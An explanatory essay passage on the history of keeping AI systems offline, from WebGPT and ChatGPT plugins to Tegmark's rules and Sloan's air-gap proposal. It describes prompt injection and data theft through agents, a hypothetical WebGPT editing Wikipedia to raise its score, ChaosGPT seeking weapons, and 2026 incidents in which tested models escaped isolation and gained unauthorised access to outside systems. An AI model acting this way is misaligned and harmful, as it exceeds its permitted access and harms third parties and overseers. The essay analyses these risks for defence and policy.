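The winner's AI then avoids disaster with probability s, the safety level its team chose. If two equally able teams choose safety levels of 0.9 and 0.5, the less careful team wins, so the other team's precautions have no effect and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 10%.

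In this model, more teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about each other's abilities can too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it would have to give up to win. But the model assumes that the first team to finish decides the outcome for everyone and that every precaution slows a team down. Isolating an AI during a few weeks of testing might cause very little delay. A team with a large lead could also take more precautions than its rivals and still win.

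Rules that applied to every competitor would remove the disadvantage of being careful, if each could check that the others were complying. Vinge did not think this would work. He wrote that progress towards such machines would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were terrified of it. He gave a good reason why competitors would be tempted to break an agreement, but did not consider how inspections or penalties might deter them.

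## Why AI systems were connected anyway, and how the advice looks now

Vinge expected competition to defeat attempts to hold AI back. In practice, companies connected their models to the internet gradually, starting while the models were still too weak to worry most people. OpenAI let a research model search the web in 2021 and gave its chatbot plugins in 2023. Personal agents with access to their owners' mailboxes came later.

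### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that looked things up on the web before answering a question. The model read a text description of a web page and wrote a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll down or quote a passage. Software carried out the command and described the result, and the model then wrote its next command. This was an early version of the loop that agents use today. Once the model had collected quotations, it wrote an answer that cited them.

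The researchers wanted answers that were more accurate and easier to check. Seeing whether a quoted source supports a claim can take a person much less time than judging whether the claim is true. People preferred the best model's answers to those written by humans using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

WebGPT had live access to the web both during and after training. Nakano and colleagues warned that a similar model that could also fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If it happened to try this without anyone having taught it, and got a better score, reinforcement learning would probably make it do so again.

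The WebGPT paper described the actual risk as very low. WebGPT could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and it seemed far from capable of getting around those limits. For the idea that a more capable system might do so, the paper cited Max Harms's science-fiction novel *Crystal Society*. It also cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the more serious risks of much more capable models. It concluded that developers should need stronger proof of safety for more capable models before giving them web access, even during training. It also suggested using tripwires to catch bad behaviour early.

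That was a reasonable assessment of WebGPT. Some badly designed websites delete a file or log a user out when a browser opens a link, but WebGPT could not fill in forms, so it could not log in to an account and had little to damage.

In their discussion of live web access, Nakano and colleagues considered only dangers that came from the model. They did not consider that a web page might contain instructions for WebGPT. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" nine months later. A hostile page could have done little more than spoil an answer, since WebGPT had no private data to steal.

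### The argument on LessWrong

Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's creators, defended the project on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate the risks of AI. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton (2022) took seriously the concern that such research would encourage people to let AI "out of the box", but thought the case for that concern was weak.

He argued that the more capable an AI is, the less access it needs to cause harm. Only heavy restrictions would therefore make a real difference to safety, and he thought these would hinder research too much to be easily justified. In the short term, he thought early exposure would help by revealing problems while little was at stake and giving organisations practice at assessing them. He still wanted researchers to assess the risks carefully beforehand, monitor their models, and hesitate before training them on tasks that require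 real effects on the world.

His critics on the forum objected to the direction of the research, though they did not think GPT-3 itself was dangerous online. WebGPT's developers were training a model to act on the open internet, where it would be hard to supervise and its actions could have permanent effects, and the critics expected other developers to do the same. They also thought Hilton had drawn the wrong conclusion about access. If a capable AI can do great harm with very little access, that seems a reason to restrict access more.

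Hilton's defenders replied that giving models web access added little danger compared with making them more intelligent. They preferred a weaker model that could do useful things to a more capable one that was safe only while isolated, because the more capable model could cause a catastrophe if it leaked even once. They thought developers should not build an AI that would do serious harm if it got out.

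That is a good rule, but developers can follow it only if they can recognise such an AI, and Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is a reason to doubt they always can. Hilton's argument about access is also weaker for moderately capable systems, which might do serious harm with a broad connection but not with a narrow one. He discussed a similar possibility, that for a time AI might be able to do serious damage but not escape from a sandbox, but did not find it a persuasive reason to avoid research like WebGPT.

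### Plugins and self-running agents

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, published on 23 March 2023, announced tools that connected the chatbot to outside services. A dozen developers, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier, built the first ones, and OpenAI added its own web browser and a tool for running code.

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT mainly to make it more useful. A language model by itself can draw only on its training data, which may be out of date. Plugins could give it recent or personal information and let it do things such as order food. Users had been asking for them since ChatGPT's launch, and outside developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. OpenAI also made a version of Hilton's argument for exposure, saying that a gradual release would let the company study the risks in real use.

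Before the launch, OpenAI's testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out sophisticated prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. OpenAI kept some of the older caution in its design. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the tool for running code had no internet access. This second limit made the tool less useful, but the company called it "the right initial tradeoff".

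These limits would have stopped a model from editing Wikipedia, but a page request alone can leak private data. OpenAI also released a plugin that let ChatGPT search a user's files, notes and emails. The company wrote that this plugin had no external effects. That was true of the plugin by itself, but combining it with a tool that requested and read outside web pages would have completed the lethal trifecta.

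Plugins from other companies were less popular than web browsing. In June 2023, Willison noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said that plugins did not yet have "product market fit", meaning enough demand from users. Willison used the browsing and code tools every day but had found no other plugin that he kept using.

Meanwhile, hobbyists had begun running GPT-4 in loops where it set itself one task after another. An anonymous user told one such agent, ChaosGPT, to be destructive and power-hungry. The *Star Trek* actor Takei writes in *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI* that it immediately searched the web for the most destructive weapons, but does not report that it did any harm. Such agents could exist without OpenAI building them, because it sold access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other people's software use them, and anyone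 with access could add the loop and the tools.

Developers learned about prompt injection by gradually connecting AI systems to the internet. Researchers could have discovered much of this on isolated systems by using invented web pages, as OpenAI now does when it trains GPT-Red. But connected products such as Bing Chat gave them a reason to look for it.

The lessons did little to slow the spread of connected systems. OpenAI's 2023 browser could not submit a form, but the company's Dots can now send email and make purchases. The stakes also rose, because companies gave models more access before anyone had found a reliable defence.

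### Tegmark's list and a "quaint" idea

A month after the launch of plugins, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the industry had already ignored the usual advice. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, summarised that advice as four things not to do with powerful AI:

- Don't teach it to write code, because that would help it improve itself.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only what it needs to help people, not how to manipulate them or gain power.
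- Don't give it a public API, because malicious people could use it in their own programs.
- Don't start an arms race, because competitors would put speed ahead of safety.

Tegmark wrote that the industry had broken all four rules, which showed that it could not regulate itself. He believed that the companies' leaders meant well, but that commercial and geopolitical pressure made it hard for them to stop, and that "no player can pause alone". The rules were his own summary of past thinking, and the companies had not agreed to follow them.

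His reason for the second rule is about what an AI learns, but a model can learn about manipulation from a stored copy of the web, and disconnecting it from the internet afterwards does not remove that knowledge. Developers had already trained GPT-3 on a huge collection of web pages before WebGPT existed. To follow the rule, they would have had to restrict the training data, which would probably have made the models much less capable.

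The third rule covers only misuse by people who build harmful programs with the model, such as the creator of ChaosGPT. Tegmark's list has no rule about a stranger who plants text for someone else's agent to read, although Greshake and colleagues had described that attack two months earlier.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares later reached a similar conclusion about the industry in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* They recall that about fifteen years earlier, sceptics insisted nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. The idea that companies might keep one in a box now seems "rather quaint" to them. Companies connect their models to the internet and let them run code, and smaller developers attach new models to every tool they can find. They say the main reason is profit, because an AI that can read a user's email and search the web earns more money.

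Their page also says that companies do not give AIs internet access during training. WebGPT was an exception as early as 2021, so some developers had moved further from isolation than the page suggests.

### Two threats that call for different limits

The advice to keep AI offline covers two dangers. The first, which Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly had in mind, is that an AI with harmful aims uses its connections to pursue them. The second is that an outsider deceives an AI that has no harmful aims and misuses the permissions its user gave it. Early writers rarely discussed the second danger, perhaps because they imagined a machine too intelligent to trick.

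The two dangers are largely independent. A loyal assistant may still be fooled by a forged email, and resisting every planted instruction doesn't guarantee that a model has the aims its makers intended. Greater intelligence makes an AI with harmful aims more dangerous. It might also make an assistant harder to deceive, but Dziemian and colleagues found no reliable relationship between capability and resistance to attack.

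Disconnection affects the two dangers differently, depending on what is cut off:

| What is cut off | An AI with harmful aims | An outsider who plants text | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contact, including with people | Cannot affect the world | Cannot reach the AI | Everything |
| The network, while people still read the answers | Can mislead people or hide flaws in its work | Can slant an answer through a file the user loads, but cannot easily receive stolen data | Current information, sending mail, online purchases |
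| Sending data and taking actions, but not reading | Can mislead people | Can slant an answer, but cannot easily receive stolen data | Sending mail, purchases, changes to accounts |
| Reading outsiders' text, but not sending or acting | Can do almost anything its permissions allow | Has no direct way to instruct the AI | Incoming mail and most of the web |

The danger from an AI with harmful aims depends mostly on what it can send out and do. Filtering its incoming mail would hardly limit it, because it doesn't need instructions from a stranger. An outsider who wants to steal data through an AI must both get instructions in and get the data out, so blocking either is enough, as Willison's trifecta implies. In principle, this makes such theft easier to prevent than the danger that the early writers feared.

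To get the protection in the third row, an agent has to read stored copies of web pages instead of live ones, as in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode. Disconnecting the inbox assistant completely would prevent theft and forged replies, but the assistant could no longer fetch new messages or answer them. A user could still search a saved copy of the mailbox with a model running offline, though the strangers' messages in that copy could distort a summary.

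### What the disclosures of July 2026 imply

Isolation can also fail, as two companies disclosed in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI announced that models it was testing in an isolated environment had reached the internet and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models in supposedly offline tests had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations' systems.

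Anthropic's cases began with a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic and the company that supplied it both relied on it being cut off from the internet, not knowing that it was connected. The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. The earliest was in April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until it searched its records in July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of the announcement had not noticed anything.

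Wrongly believing that a system is isolated can be more dangerous than knowing it is connected, because people drop their other precautions. Anthropic had run these tests without the monitoring and filters that protect its public products, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards. Both wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, which is a sensible purpose for a test. But with fewer safeguards, isolation became the main protection, and when it failed, little else prevented the models from reaching other people's computers.

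Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standards as any other system its models run in. It listed several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the records while it runs. These are ordinary engineering precautions, so Anthropic's cases support checking that test systems are isolated more than they support giving up on isolation. OpenAI's case is harder to attribute to an oversight.

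The disclosures show that some models can now do real damage outside their test environments, which makes isolation more valuable than it was for WebGPT. But the period Hilton discussed, when AI could do serious damage but couldn't escape from a sandbox, may be short.

Anthropic's models were working on the tasks they had been given, but in places where nobody meant them to go. Leinster's Joe and the computer network in Hogan's novel cause trouble in much the same way. Neither of the two dangers described above quite fits what happened, because Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and no outsider had deceived them.

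Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity company NyxLab, said that safety increasingly depends on what authority an AI has, which actions need approval, and how to keep it within the scope of its task (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). This matches the six agencies' advice on agents, and such limits can still help when isolation fails.

### Disconnecting the targets

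Some people now want to disconnect the things an AI might attack instead of the AI itself. In April 2026, three months before the disclosures, the novelist Robin Sloan suggested this in *The Galactica option* (Sloan, 2026) as part of the effort to strengthen computer security against AI hackers. The name comes from the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which an old warship survives an attack by machines because its computers are not networked.

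Sloan doubts that most things need to be online, including refrigerators, electricity substations and his own car. He thinks many devices were connected early this century only because it was possible, and that in many cases the danger now clearly outweighs the benefits. He estimates that an air gap makes a system about 1,000 times more secure, but gives no evidence for the figure. He also admits that air gaps can fail and mentions the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, which he places at Fordo, although the target was Natanz.

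Unlike the older advice, his proposal does not depend on every developer following it. The owner of a substation can disconnect it whatever the AI companies do. An air gap also makes remote attacks harder, whether the attacker is a criminal, a deceived agent or an AI with aims of its own.

The owner bears the disadvantages of keeping equipment offline. Engineers may have to visit a disconnected substation to repair a fault or update its software, and the operator may learn about a problem later. The owner of a refrigerator loses almost nothing by disconnecting it. Because the disadvantages vary this much, each owner has to decide separately, and may give too little weight to the harm an attack would do to other people.

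Sloan's approach is least useful for a mailbox, which has to be connected to receive messages. But much of what a thief would want from a mailbox is in old messages. A user could move these to storage the agent cannot reach and leave the agent only the recent messages it needs for its work.
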